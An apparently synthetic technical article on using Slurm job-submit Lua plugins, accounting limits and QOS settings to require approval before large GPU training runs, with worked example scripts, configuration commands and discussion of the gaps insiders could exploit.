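# Using Slurm's job-submit plugins, quality-of-service limits and account quotas to approve large AI training jobs

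## How Slurm handles a job, and what approving a run requires

Slurm is an open-source program that manages computing clusters, which are large groups of machines joined by a fast network. It queues users' requests for machines and decides which of them run, when and where. Engineers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designed it in the early 2000s, and many supercomputers and some AI developers' training clusters now run it. SchedMD develops the software, publishes its manuals and releases a major version every six months, numbered by year and month (25.11 came out in November 2025). Jacobsen (2026) reported in the talk *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* that NVIDIA now supports SchedMD's products.

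Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. On a Slurm cluster, teams normally have to request those GPUs through Slurm, which makes it a natural place to enforce a rule that nobody starts a very large run alone. A company may want this rule to control spending, or to ensure that someone else reviews the plan before an employee can train a powerful model. Slurm can already cap, refuse or delay jobs, but these controls exist to keep people who share a cluster from crowding each other out, not to stop an employee determined to avoid approval.

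### A cluster, a rule and a planned run

Suppose a company owns a cluster of 1,024 machines, or nodes, with eight GPUs each, for a total of 8,192 GPUs. The company requires approval for any job above 512 GPUs or 50,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour.) A team wants 2,048 GPUs, a quarter of the cluster, for 30 days. That is 2,048 × 24 × 30 = 1,474,560 GPU-hours, more than 29 times the GPU-hour threshold.

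The rule needs both a GPU-hour threshold and a GPU-count threshold. Without the GPU count, somebody could use 2,000 GPUs for a day without triggering the rule, because that is only 48,000 GPU-hours. A job on 512 GPUs could run for 30 days and use 368,640 GPU-hours if the rule checked only the GPU count.

### From request to record

In Slurm's vocabulary the team is asking for a job: a claim on certain machines for a stated time. The training run is the whole effort to train the model. A month-long run would in practice take many jobs, but one will do for now. The usual way to ask is to write a short script and hand it to the command `sbatch`:

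```
#!/bin/sh
#SBATCH --nodes=256
#SBATCH --gpus-per-node=8
#SBATCH --time=30-00:00:00
srun ./train_model
```

The `#SBATCH` lines request 256 nodes, eight GPUs per node and a 30-day time limit. According to SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling*, a job gets no GPUs unless it requests them. The last line starts the training program once the nodes are ready.

The `sbatch` command turns these options into a structured request, attaches the user's numeric ID and sends it to slurmctld, Slurm's central controller. A company's own tools can also submit jobs over HTTP through an optional program called slurmrestd, which authenticates every connection and every request separately, according to SchedMD's *REST API Details*. SchedMD's manual page for the program specifies that a caller can present a user name and a signed token, or, on the same machine, use a local socket if it runs under the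 same user ID as slurmrestd. A newer route is Slurm Bridge, which lets Slurm choose machines for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers. Jacobsen explained that Slurm only allocates the resources in this case. It receives no script and starts no process, because Kubernetes launches the work.

What slurmctld does next, and in what order, matters a good deal for approval. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* puts the job-submit plugins first: site-written code that the controller runs on each request, and that can change or refuse it. Only afterwards does slurmctld check that the options are valid for this user, including the partition and the limits. A partition is a named group of nodes with its own access rules and size limits. Partitions may overlap, so a node can belong to several, and most people think of them as queues. (The word is a leftover. Jette and Wickberg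 (2023), in *Architecture of the Slurm Workload Manager*, trace it to an older system whose partitions had to be separate.)

If the new job has the highest priority of those that could run, slurmctld looks for nodes at once and, if the site allows it, may interrupt less important jobs to free some. If the job doesn't have the highest priority, slurmctld checks only that it could run on an empty cluster, then queues it. The user's command almost immediately returns a job number with a list of nodes, a job number with a notice that the job is waiting, or an error.

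A person can't read a training plan "almost immediately." The human decision has to come either before the request, so that a plugin can look up the result, or after it, while the job waits in the queue.

When 256 nodes become free, the script starts on the first of them. Each node runs a background program called slurmd, which carries out the work sent to it. At the `srun` line, the script requests a step from slurmctld. A step is a set of tasks launched inside the job, and one job can contain many steps, run in sequence or in parallel. In response, slurmctld returns a digitally signed credential listing the step's resources, and `srun` sends the credential and the program's name to slurmd on the first node. That slurmd verifies the signature and forwards the request to the other nodes. Each slurmd then confirms that the job has not been cancelled and starts a helper process, which switches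 to the user's identity and launches the program.

The controller has no direct part in this last stage, because SchedMD wanted to limit the load on a program the whole cluster depends on. The signature therefore proves that slurmctld granted these nodes to this step, but it is not evidence of what the program computes.

A job ends when its tasks finish, when someone cancels it or when its time runs out. In the last two cases, slurmctld signals slurmd on each of the job's nodes to stop the job. slurmd then signals the tasks to quit, waits, kills any that remain and runs the site's clean-up script, if there is one. If the site uses slurmdbd, the program that handles access to Slurm's accounting database, Slurm stores one record for the job and others for its steps, which users and managers can read with `sacct`. A site can instead keep accounting records in a plain text file, according to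 SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*, but slurmdbd can serve several clusters and also stores the accounts, users and limits that slurmctld enforces.

Trackable resources, or TRES, are the resources Slurm can count and limit. According to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*, these include processor cores, memory, nodes and energy by default, but an administrator has to add GPUs by name in the configuration. Otherwise, Slurm can't enforce a limit on GPU-hours. Slurm's limits on use over time are in minutes, so the company's 50,000 GPU-hours is 3,000,000 GPU-minutes, and the planned run needs 88,473,600.

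### Software for people who share a machine

Jette, Dunlap and colleagues (2002), in *SLURM* (then an acronym for Simple Linux Utility for Resource Management), assumed a cluster under one administration with a common body of users. They described their security model as simple. Any user could submit jobs, cancel their own and view the whole configuration, but only root, the all-powerful account on a Unix machine, could change the configuration or cancel other people's jobs. They used cryptography to authenticate users because they did not assume that the network was physically secure, but they did not have disobedient employees in mind.

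Slurm's designers intended an external scheduler, rather than Slurm alone, to carry out complicated site policy by submitting, holding and reordering jobs through Slurm's programming interface. The nearest thing to a gate in the 2002 design was a "partition key", which would keep ordinary users from submitting directly to certain partitions so that they could not interfere with the external scheduler.

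Slurm has since absorbed much of that work. In 2023, Jette and Wickberg listed enforcing administrative policies among its main functions. But its manuals still reflect the aim of sharing a cluster. SchedMD's *Overview* describes Slurm as arbitrating "contention for resources", and its *Resource Limits* describes a cap on running jobs as a way to keep some balance between users. The database limits are also off by default. Until an administrator sets `AccountingStorageEnforce`, slurmctld applies only the policies in the cluster's own configuration. *Workload Schedulers* (Sliwko and Getov, 2025) repeats an older finding that administrators rarely change the default configuration. A company with 8,192 GPUs to guard has more reason than most to change it, and must do so before the database limits take effect.

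### Three insiders

How strong an approval rule must be depends on whom it has to stop.

The engineer who submitted the script above is an ordinary user, who can submit jobs and cancel their own within the limits others have set.

A Slurm account groups users who share limits and usage, and a site can appoint a "coordinator" for each account. According to SchedMD's *User Permissions*, coordinators can add users and sub-accounts, change limits, and cancel jobs or move them to another account, all within their own part of the account tree. They cannot raise a limit above that of the parent account. SchedMD says a coordinator "should be a trusted person". Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory, uses coordinators, and its *Slurm commands for Computing Coordinators* explains how they can change who may run jobs under an account and impose or remove constraints on a user.

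An administrator can change anything in slurmctld as if they were root. Many administrators also have root on the machines themselves, which lets them start a program on a node without going through Slurm. Slurm also has an operator role between coordinator and administrator, but the most important distinction is between people who work under the limits, people who set them for a group, and people who can rewrite all of them.

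### Five requirements

An approval rule that is to hold against any of these people has to meet five requirements.

1. Every large run meets the check. The rule has to cover `sbatch`, its sister commands, slurmrestd and Kubernetes alike. It also has to cover work that a job starts by remote login, since some methods of launching parallel programs do this and the tasks then run outside Slurm's monitoring and control. SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide* recommends two remedies, a clean-up script that removes such tasks when the job ends and a module called `pam_slurm_adopt`, which ties remote connections to the job. Size is another way out. Thirty jobs of 512 GPUs, each lasting four days, add up to exactly the planned run, and none of them crosses either threshold. So the company has to count by training run as well as by job.

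2. Someone other than the submitter decides. This sounds like the easy one. But an account manager who submits a job and then raises the limit that was blocking it has approved their own request, even if every step was within their powers.

3. What runs matches what was approved. Slurm can compare numbers: GPUs, nodes, hours. It is much worse placed to compare programs, because the script may be a single line that starts a file on a shared disk, and somebody can edit that file between the approval and the start. A remedy is to record a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and settings at approval and compare it when the job starts, which is work that the site has to add.

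4. Later changes need fresh approval. A job that waits in the queue for a week is open to changes for a week, and the same plugins that check submissions can SchedMD says, also control updates. Restarts are more awkward. A job on 256 nodes for a month may well lose a node, and Jacobsen described a feature, new in 25.11, that puts such a job back in the queue quickly so that it can resume. Nobody will want to wake an approver at every hardware fault. The sensible reading is that an approval covers restarts of the same request, and that a larger size, a longer time limit or a different program voids it.

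5. Nobody can quietly alter the record. The entries in slurmdbd are a good start, but an administrator can change or delete users and accounts there, and whoever controls the underlying database can change the rest. The company needs a copy that its cluster administrators cannot edit. Version 25.11 makes this easier, since Slurm can now send a job's details to Kafka, a system for streaming records between programs, when the job starts as well as when it ends. The approval must also point to the right job, and job numbers are poor labels for that: they start again after 67,043,328, and a requeued job keeps its old one. The same version introduced an identifier called the SLUID, which is unique to each run of a job and which Slurm never reuses. Because the SLUID changes at every restart, the approval record has to list each one as it appears.

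## Job-submit plugins: checking each request as it arrives

A job-submit plugin is the earliest place within slurmctld where a company can apply its own rules. An administrator names the plugins in Slurm's main configuration file, with a line such as `JobSubmitPlugins=require_timelimit,lua`. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* lists the eight that come with Slurm. Most do one small thing. For example, `require_timelimit` refuses any job that doesn't state a time limit. The `lua` plugin, which matters most here, runs `job_submit.lua`, a file the site writes itself in Lua, a small scripting language.

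### The two functions

The file must define two functions. slurmctld calls `slurm_job_submit` when somebody requests a new job, and `slurm_job_modify` when somebody tries to change an existing one.

`slurm_job_submit` receives the request, a list of partitions open to the user, and the submitting user's numeric ID. The request contains only what the user stated, because slurmctld has not yet filled in any defaults. SchedMD designed it this way so that a site can require users to state something, such as the number of nodes, instead of accepting the default.

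The Lua plugin's source code, *job_submit_lua.c* (Auble, 2010), filters the partition list by the user's group memberships and by whether a partition is for root only. It ignores restrictions on which accounts and QOS tiers may use a partition, so the list can include partitions that the job isn't allowed to use.

The script can rewrite almost any field of the request, including the partition, account, time limit, priority and text of the batch script, but not the job's owner. For example, Slurm's own sample script moves every job that requests a GPU into a partition called `gpu`, whatever partition the user chose.

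The function then returns `slurm.SUCCESS` to let the request continue to slurmctld's own checks, or `slurm.ERROR` or a more specific Slurm error code to refuse it. The script can also send the user a message, whether or not it refuses the request. If a site uses several plugins, Slurm runs them in the order listed on the configuration line until one refuses the request (Jette, 2010, *job_submit.c*). Each plugin receives the request with any changes made by earlier plugins, so a plugin that changes the size of jobs should come before the one that measures them.

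`slurm_job_modify` works the same way, except that it receives the requested changes together with the existing job record. Nielsen (2022), in *job_submit.lua.example script error*, reported that slurmctld was discarding the messages his script sent from this function, so users whose changes failed wouldn't know why. SchedMD added support for these messages in version 23.02.

### Which requests reach the script

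`slurm_job_submit` runs for every new job, whether the user submits it with `sbatch`, `salloc` (for an interactive session), `srun` outside a job, or slurmrestd. `slurm_job_modify` runs for changes made with `scontrol` (the command-line tool for inspecting and altering jobs), the graphical tool `sview`, or slurmrestd. Together, they cover much of the company's first requirement, that every large run is checked.

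SchedMD defines the functions only for submissions and modifications, so neither one runs when a waiting job starts, when an administrator changes a limit in the accounting database, or when a job launches a step. The last case matters most, because someone who has obtained 2,048 GPUs for 30 days can launch one program after another on them without the plugin running again. Checking the job's size does limit the size of its steps, since steps can't use more machines than their job holds.

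Privileged users cannot skip the job-submit plugins. In Slurm's source code, the controller function that validates a new job calls the plugins without testing who submitted it. Jette's code, which runs the plugins in turn, has no such test either, for submissions or for changes. A user's rank matters only just before the plugins run. Operators and administrators may set a job's priority or raise it above the normal range, and only administrators may write the job's `admin_comment` field or have nodes rebooted.

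So root's jobs go through the plugin as well. What the script does with them is up to whoever wrote it, and Slurm's sample script returns success at once if the submitter is root, with a comment explaining that it shouldn't block any activity from root. A site that starts from the sample, as many will, inherits that exemption without having decided on it. The company should delete those lines from both functions. (An administrator who can edit the script can of course put them back.)

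### Measuring a request

The company's rule covers jobs above 512 GPUs or 50,000 GPU-hours, so the script needs a number of GPUs and a number of hours. No single field holds the first one. Which field contains the GPUs depends on how the user asked for them:

| Option | Field in the request | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| `--gpus` | `tres_per_job` | nothing |
| `--gpus-per-node`, `--gres=gpu:` | `tres_per_node` | nodes |
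| `--gpus-per-task` | `tres_per_task` | tasks |
| `--gpus-per-socket` | `tres_per_socket` | sockets per node, and nodes |

Plugin writers have repeatedly had trouble finding GPU requests made with `--gpus`. Öhman (2020), in *Where does --gpus=X flag show up in job_descriptor*, had a working script that read an older field called `gres`, but couldn't find where the newer option was stored. SchedMD's engineer explained that `gres` survives only as another name for `tres_per_node`. Later that year Hansen (2020), in *Getting --gpus -request in job_submit.lua*, asked the users' mailing list why `tres_per_node` was empty for jobs submitted with `--gpus=2`. Christopher Coffey, an administrator whose plugin assigned GPU jobs to a QOS and a partition, replied that he had started encouraging his users to write `--gpus=1` because it was simpler. He then realized that his plugin no longer picked up their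 GPU requests, so its rule had stopped applying to them even though nothing had crashed.

The problem is worse for ratios between resources. In *Enforcing relative resource restrictions in submission script*, a February 2024 thread on the same list, an administrator wanted to allow at most 4 processor cores and 48 GB of memory per GPU, and called checking all the ways a user could state these a "rabbit hole".

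A text field that the user leaves blank, such as `tres_per_job`, reads as `nil`, Lua's word for no value. A blank number field usually reads as `NO_VAL` (4,294,967,294), which Slurm reserves for this purpose, though some smaller fields use `NO_VAL16` (65,534). In *What is the complete logic to calculate node number in job_submit.lua* (taleintervenor, 2022), the node count held `NO_VAL` if the user hadn't given one, and the fallback, tasks per node, could hold `NO_VAL16`. A misspelled field name also reads as `nil`, without any error, so a typo in the script looks the same as a blank field.

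Suppose the company's first attempt multiplies `tres_per_node` by `min_nodes` and by `time_limit`, and treats missing text as zero. It would get the planned run right, and these others badly wrong:

| Request | True size | Script's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 nodes, 8 GPUs each, 30 days | 2,048 GPUs, 1,474,560 GPU-hours | the same | flagged |
| `--gpus=2048`, 30 days, no node count | 2,048 GPUs, 1,474,560 GPU-hours | 0 GPUs | accepted |
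| 8 GPUs per node, 1 hour, no node count | 8 GPUs, 8 GPU-hours | 34,359,738,352 GPUs | flagged |
| 1 node, 8 GPUs, no time limit (default 1 day) | 8 GPUs, 192 GPU-hours | 572,662,306 GPU-hours | flagged |

Users will report the last two errors within the hour, but nobody will report the second. A fix that also treats blank numbers as zero makes things worse. A job on 512 GPUs with no time limit would then count as zero GPU-hours, although it could use 368,640 on a partition with a 30-day default.

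The script can't look up the final values because slurmctld sets them after the plugins finish. If the node count is missing, slurmctld uses the number of nodes the user named, or one if the user named none, and raises it to the partition's minimum if necessary. It fills in a missing time limit from the partition's default. It also expands job arrays after the plugins finish. An array is a single request for many similar jobs, and the plugin receives the list of jobs as text, such as `1-30`, along with the size of one job. A script that ignores this text would accept thirty 512-GPU jobs as if they were one.

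### A script for the company's rule

The safest approach is to reject any GPU request that leaves out a number the script needs, instead of having the script estimate it. The user can add the number and resubmit in seconds.

```lua
local MAX_GPUS, MAX_GPU_HOURS, GPUS_PER_NODE = 512, 50000, 8

-- Turn a blank or zero number into nil.
local function known(v)
   if v == slurm.NO_VAL or v == 0 then return nil end
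   return v
end

-- Count GPUs in text such as "gres/gpu:8"; nil if the count is unclear.
local function gpus_in(text)
   local total = 0
   for item in string.gmatch(text or "", "[^,]+") do
      if string.find(item, "gpu") then
         local n = tonumber(string.match(item, "[:=](%d+)$"))
         if n == nil then return nil end
         total = total + n
      end
   end
   return total
end

local function refuse(why)
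   slurm.log_user("%s", why)
   return slurm.ERROR
end

function slurm_job_submit(job_desc, part_list, submit_uid)
   local per_job  = gpus_in(job_desc.tres_per_job)
   local per_node = gpus_in(job_desc.tres_per_node)
   local per_task = gpus_in(job_desc.tres_per_task)
   if not (per_job and per_node and per_task)
         or job_desc.tres_per_socket then
      return refuse("Give a number of GPUs per job, node or task.")
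   end
   if job_desc.shared == slurm.JOB_SHARED_NONE then
      per_node = math.max(per_node, GPUS_PER_NODE)
   end
   if per_job + per_node + per_task == 0 then
      return slurm.SUCCESS
   end

   local nodes   = known(job_desc.max_nodes)
   local tasks   = known(job_desc.num_tasks)
   local minutes = known(job_desc.time_limit)
   if not minutes or (per_node > 0 and not nodes)
         or (per_task > 0 and not tasks) then
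      return refuse("State --time, and --nodes or --ntasks.")
   end

   local gpus  = math.max(per_job, per_node * (nodes or 0),
                          per_task * (tasks or 0))
   local hours = gpus * minutes / 60
   if gpus > MAX_GPUS or hours > MAX_GPU_HOURS then
      job_desc.admin_comment = string.format(
         "NEEDS APPROVAL: %d GPUs, %.0f GPU-hours", gpus, hours)
      job_desc.priority = 0
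      slurm.log_user("This job needs approval before it can start.")
   end
   return slurm.SUCCESS
end
```

For the planned run, the script finds 8 GPUs per node, 256 nodes and 43,200 minutes, and correctly calculates 2,048 GPUs and 1,474,560 GPU-hours. Both are over the threshold, so the script marks the job and lets it into the queue. Submitting the same run with `--gpus=2048` gives the same result.

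`gpus_in` accepts requests with or without a GPU model in them, and returns `nil` for anything that doesn't end in a plain number. The script tests `shared` to catch jobs that ask for exclusive use of nodes, and counts all eight GPUs in each node for them, even if the request names none. `known` treats zero as blank because Slurm sometimes uses zero to mean "no maximum", and multiplying by it would give a total of zero GPUs for a job of any size. For a range such as `--nodes=1-256`, the script uses the upper end. It treats a request for unlimited time as a huge number of hours, so the request goes to the approver.

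The mark goes into `admin_comment` because slurmctld rejects submissions in which ordinary users set that field. Setting the priority to zero holds the job, but the source code suggests that slurmctld records this as the user's own hold, which is too weak on its own. The script also checks only one array element at a time. Until the company can add up the jobs of a whole run, it could refuse all GPU arrays.

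Somebody could still submit a small job and then enlarge it while it waits. In a request for a change, every field that is not changing is blank, so copying the checks above into `slurm_job_modify` would not work. The script would have to combine the new values with those in the existing record, and that record doesn't include the number of tasks. A blunter rule is easier to get right:

```lua
local SIZE = {"min_nodes", "max_nodes", "num_tasks", "shared",
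   "tres_per_job", "tres_per_node", "tres_per_task", "tres_per_socket"}

function slurm_job_modify(job_desc, job_rec, part_list, modify_uid)
   for _, field in ipairs(SIZE) do
      local v = job_desc[field]
      if v ~= nil and v ~= slurm.NO_VAL and v ~= slurm.NO_VAL16 then
         return refuse("To change a job's size, submit a new job.")
      end
   end
   local new = job_desc.time_limit
   if new ~= slurm.NO_VAL
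         and (new == 0 or new > job_rec.time_limit) then
      return refuse("To lengthen a job, submit a new one.")
   end
   return slurm.SUCCESS
end
```

This is stricter than necessary, since it also stops people from shrinking a job. But it meets the requirement that a larger size or longer time needs fresh approval, and it applies to administrators too.

The script's estimate doesn't have to be the only check. After the plugins have run, slurmctld fills in the defaults, counts the job's nodes, GPUs and other resources, and then compares those counts with any limits in the accounting database. Because the limits apply to the counts slurmctld has made, they are a good second check behind a script that relies on the user's numbers.

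### Locks and errors

SchedMD warns that only one copy of the script can run at a time, and that slurmctld holds internal locks while it runs, which block most of the controller's other work. If the script takes a tenth of a second, the cluster can accept at most ten jobs a second. If it waited ten minutes for a manager's approval, most of the controller's work would stop for those ten minutes.

The plugin therefore can't wait for a human decision, and it shouldn't wait for a slow computer either. If the script queries an approval service over the network, an outage or slowdown in that service can hold up the whole cluster. The plugin also can't safely query slurmctld itself. In the support ticket *Add example job_submit/colorize plugin*, a developer described a C plugin that asked the controller for details of a node and never got a reply, probably because the controller could not answer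 until the plugin finished. Approvers can instead write their decisions to a small file on the controller's own disk, which the script then reads. For facts about the cluster, the script can use the tables of current jobs and reservations that the Lua plugin already supplies.

An approval rule should refuse jobs when something goes wrong, so how the script fails matters as much as how fast it runs. Slurm refuses jobs after some failures but not others.

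If the script stops with an error, for instance by comparing `nil` with a number, the plugin refuses the job and sends the user the error text. If the function finishes without returning a number, the plugin accepts the job and writes a line in the log, so a forgotten `return` at the end of a branch lets through every job in that branch. The company should test each branch with a request that ought to fail.

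slurmctld will not start if the script is invalid, which includes lacking either of the two functions. Once slurmctld is running, the plugin checks the file's modification time at every submission and reloads the file if it is newer. If the new version is broken or the file is missing, Slurm keeps using the last version that worked and logs an error.

That fallback is sensible for a shared machine, because a typing mistake doesn't stop everyone's work, but it can leave an outdated approval rule in force. If an administrator lowers the threshold from 512 GPUs to 256 and makes a mistake elsewhere in the file, the old threshold still applies while the administrator believes the new one does. The mistake comes to light at the next restart, when slurmctld won't start. The plugin also won't load an older copy of the file if somebody restores it with its original modification date. Administrators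 can detect both problems by checking the log after each change and submitting a test job that the new rule should catch.

### Lua, C and filters on the user's side

A site can also write its plugin in C, but SchedMD generally recommends Lua because it is easier to write and maintain and depends much less on Slurm's internal data structures. A C plugin can use every structure and function in slurmctld, which is more than the Lua interface offers, but the company's rule needs only Lua. If a C plugin declares which version of Slurm it is for, other versions will not load it. Otherwise, it may load and then fail in ways that SchedMD calls difficult to diagnose. Slurm has a major release every six months, so the site would have to rebuild and test the plugin regularly. C code also runs inside the controller without the protection that limits a Lua error to one refused job.

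Some sites don't control slurmctld. TensorWave, which rents out GPU clusters, lets customers supply their own `job_submit.lua` to change or deny requests, according to its *Job Submission Lua Plugin*. The file sits in a directory for the customer's use, so anyone with write access to that directory can change the rules.

A `cli_filter` plugin runs inside `sbatch`, `salloc` and `srun` on the user's side, before these commands contact slurmctld. It can set default options, inspect or change the finished request, and record the job number after submission. According to SchedMD's *cli_filter Plugin API*, it has two advantages over a job-submit plugin. It can read all of the command's options in one consistent form, and it can safely run slow operations such as quota checks, because they delay only the user submitting the job.

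The filter also runs in a program that the user controls. SchedMD says that a site must not rely on it for security, because a user can run the command with a configuration that leaves the filter out. SchedMD also says that any policy in a filter should be in a job-submit plugin too. Requests through slurmrestd don't use these commands, so the filter never applies to them.

The filter can contact the approval service, wait as long as necessary for a reply, tell the user what is missing, and attach an approval number to the request. The job-submit script then looks up that number in its local file and compares the approved size with the requested size. Users who bypass the filter lose its help, but the script still checks their requests.

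The number should go in the job's `comment` field rather than in an environment variable (a named setting that a program inherits from the user's session). Abecassis, who worked with Slurm at NVIDIA, found that his script could not read these variables for jobs started with `srun` (*Can't get/set environment in job_submit.lua*, 2021). SchedMD's engineer explained that `sbatch` sends them to slurmctld, but `srun` and `salloc` communicate directly with the compute nodes. A rule that depends on an environment variable therefore works only for batch jobs.

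### The program behind the request

For a batch job, the plugin also receives the text of the script, and slurmctld stores its own copy, so the engineer can't alter that text by editing the original file while the job waits. In the planned run, the script includes the line `srun ./train_model`. The plugin gets only the program's name from this line, and the name doesn't show whether the program trains a language model or simulates the weather, what data it reads, or whether it is the version the approver looked at. For an interactive job, the plugin doesn't receive even the name, because the user types the commands after Slurm allocates the machines.

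If the controller can read the shared disk, a Lua script could compute the fingerprint of `train_model` at submission, but only while holding the locks. The fingerprint needs to be compared when the job starts, after the job-submit plugin has finished. Even a matching fingerprint covers only that file, and a general-purpose training program can produce very different models depending on the settings and data it loads.

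## Associations and account quotas: capping what a group can use

After the job-submit script, Slurm checks the limits in its accounting database. Some of these limits apply to a team's combined jobs, so they can restrict a run even if somebody has split it into smaller jobs.

### Associations and the account tree

Slurm attaches these limits to associations, which are database records that each join a cluster, an account, a user and, if the site wants, a partition. A user who works under two accounts has two associations, each with its own limits and record of use. In *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset*, Cochard and Simon (2026) counted 945 users, 101 accounts and 1,053 associations on a French physics centre's cluster.

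The associations form a tree. On the example cluster, which we can call `alpha`, it might look like this:

```
alpha (the cluster)
└── research
    ├── language
    │   ├── ana
    │   └── ben
    └── vision
        └── ana
```

The root association, which is the cluster's own record, is at the top of the tree. Accounts can contain other accounts to any depth, and users are at the ends of the branches. Ana appears twice because she works for both teams.

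Limits whose names start with `Max` mostly apply to a single job, and users inherit them. For each limit, slurmctld checks the user's association, then the accounts above it, then the cluster, and uses the first value it finds. If it finds none, there is no limit. The company should therefore set these limits on `alpha`, so that they also cover accounts added later. An administrator can make an exception for Ben by setting a different value, even a higher one, on his association.

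Limits whose names start with `Grp` instead cap the combined use of everything at and below the point where an administrator sets them. Ole, an administrator moving to Slurm from another scheduler, wanted to limit each user to 1,000 processor cores. He set `GrpTRES` on the root account, expecting every user to inherit it, but then found one user running on 1,080. SchedMD's engineer explained that a `Grp` limit creates a group and caps its total, so a cap for each user has to go on each user's association. If the company tried to cap each researcher at 512 GPUs by setting `GrpTRES` on `research`, all of its researchers would have to share 512 GPUs.

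Raising the limit on a child account doesn't loosen a `Grp` limit on its parent. If `research` has a cap of 1,024 GPUs and its child `language` has a cap of 2,048, the language team still gets at most 1,024. The most important caps therefore belong on upper accounts, where the coordinators of lower accounts can't change them. A cap on `research` also covers Ana, who could otherwise use up the language team's allowance and then the vision team's.

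### Turning enforcement on

By default, slurmctld does not enforce limits stored in the database, because `AccountingStorageEnforce` is empty. In a guide to sharing a GPU cluster, AWS Labs describes a cluster at this stage, where the database records every job under the right user, but no team has a cap and whoever submits first gets the GPUs.

The setting takes a list of options:

- `associations` stops users from running jobs under an account unless they have an association with it.
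- `limits` applies the limits on associations.
- `qos` requires every job to have a valid QOS, either by name or by default.
- `safe` starts a job only if it can finish within any limit on GPU-minutes. Without `safe`, slurmctld starts the job anyway and kills it when it reaches the limit.

The last three also turn on `associations`, and `safe` turns on `limits` too. `qos` does not turn on `limits`, so a site that lists only `qos` gets no caps from its associations. ManKier's *slurm.conf*, a copy of the manual page for Slurm's main configuration file, also lists `nojobs` and `nosteps`, which make Slurm stop recording jobs or their steps. The company should never use either, because it needs those records.

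*Experiencing issue when have "AccountingStorageEnforce" in slurm.conf* (Dennis, 2022) describes two problems that arose on the same day at NEC Labs. The site's limit of four GPUs per user on its GPU partition had no effect because the `AccountingStorageEnforce` line was missing. When Dennis added the line, another user could no longer submit jobs, so he removed it and lost the limits again. SchedMD's engineer found that none of the site's associations had access to `normal`, the QOS that Slurm gives a job by default. After Dennis granted everyone access to it, the line worked.

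A company that already has users on its cluster should check their associations and QOS access before turning on enforcement. It should also monitor the configuration file line that enables enforcement, because removing that line and restarting slurmctld switches off every limit described in this section.

### Six limits for the example cluster

The configuration below applies the company's thresholds to every job on `alpha` and adds three caps for the language team. The value 3,000,000 is the 50,000 GPU-hours converted to GPU-minutes.

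```
# In slurm.conf
AccountingStorageType=accounting_storage/slurmdbd
AccountingStorageTRES=gres/gpu
AccountingStorageEnforce=limits,qos,safe

# Commands that store the limits in the database
sacctmgr modify cluster where name=alpha set \
   MaxTRESPerJob=gres/gpu=512 \
   MaxTRESMinsPerJob=gres/gpu=3000000 \
   MaxWallDurationPerJob=4-00:00:00
sacctmgr modify account where name=language set \
   GrpTRES=gres/gpu=1024 \
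   GrpTRESRunMins=gres/gpu=3000000 \
   GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=3000000
```

SchedMD documents a different response for almost every limit:

| Limit | What it caps | Value | What happens to a job that breaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `MaxTRESPerJob` | GPUs in one job | 512 | waits in the queue |
| `MaxTRESMinsPerJob` | GPU-hours in one job | 50,000 | waits with `safe`; otherwise slurmctld kills it at the limit |
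| `MaxWallDurationPerJob` | length of one job | 4 days | slurmctld refuses it at submission |
| `GrpTRES` | the team's GPUs in use at once | 1,024 | waits until other jobs free some GPUs |
| `GrpTRESRunMins` | GPU-hours that the team's running jobs still have ahead of them | 50,000 | waits until running jobs have less time left |
| `GrpTRESMins` | the team's GPU-hours over time | 50,000 | waits with `safe`; otherwise slurmctld kills the team's running GPU jobs at the limit |

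If `MaxTRESPerJob` were the only limit, the planned run on 2,048 GPUs would enter the queue and stay there, because it would still exceed the limit however long it waited. Raising the limit on the association would let the run through, but it would also let through any other job of that size from the same users. A QOS is a better way to make the exception, because its limits take precedence over the association's.

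The user may not know that the job is stuck. SchedMD's engineer told Ole that slurmctld doesn't check a job's limits until it considers starting the job. Until then, the queue lists low priority as the reason for the wait. A site can avoid this by setting the `DenyOnLimit` flag on the job's QOS, which makes slurmctld refuse an oversized job at submission, according to SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)*. Refusal is clearer for the user, but it leaves no job in the queue for an approver to release.

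By default, slurmctld skips a job that has hit an association limit and tries the next one. If a site sets `assoc_limit_stop`, slurmctld won't start any lower-priority job in the same partition, so one oversized, unapproved request could hold up every job behind it. The company should leave that option off.

**`MaxTRESMinsPerJob`.** With `safe`, a job that requests more than 50,000 GPU-hours waits. Without `safe` or any limit on GPU count, the planned run would start on 2,048 GPUs and be killed when it reached 50,000 GPU-hours, a little more than 24 hours later. The team would lose any unsaved work, and the company would have allowed a day of unapproved training.

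Setting `MaxWallDurationPerJob` to four days keeps any job that also obeys the 512-GPU limit under 50,000 GPU-hours, because 512 GPUs running for four days use 49,152. The drawback is that small jobs that need longer have to save their progress and restart every four days.

**`GrpTRES`.** A limit on each job doesn't cap the total a person can use by submitting several. White (2016) raised this problem in *Questions regarding resource limits*, about a cap on nodes per job at Washington State University, and SchedMD's engineer recommended capping each user's total instead. When White tried a cap of two nodes per user, two small jobs on the same node used it up, because Slurm counted the node once for each job. The engineer then suggested counting processors. For the same reason, the company should count GPUs, not nodes.

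With a cap of 1,024 GPUs, the thirty 512-GPU jobs that add up to the planned run could go only two at a time, so they would take 60 days instead of 30. Cochard and Simon report that every account at the French centre has a cap of this kind, between 2,000 and 9,600 processors at once on a cluster that grew to about 46,000.

**`GrpTRESRunMins`** caps the total GPU time that a group's running jobs have left. To calculate that total, slurmctld multiplies each running job's GPUs by its remaining time and adds up the results. A new 512-GPU job with a four-day limit counts as 49,152 GPU-hours, so under a cap of about 50,000 GPU-hours, a second one can't start until about 100 minutes before the first is due to end. Thirty such jobs would take about 118 days if each ran to its time limit.

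This limit restricts short jobs much less. The team could split the same run into 120 one-day jobs. Four of those can run at once under the limit, so the team would use 2,048 GPUs and finish in the original 30 days. `GrpTRES` prevents this by capping the team at 1,024 GPUs regardless of job length.

**`GrpTRESMins`** is the only one of the six limits that counts finished jobs, so it is the closest to a budget. If the site doesn't use the `safe` setting, one person's overrun can kill the whole team's running GPU jobs.

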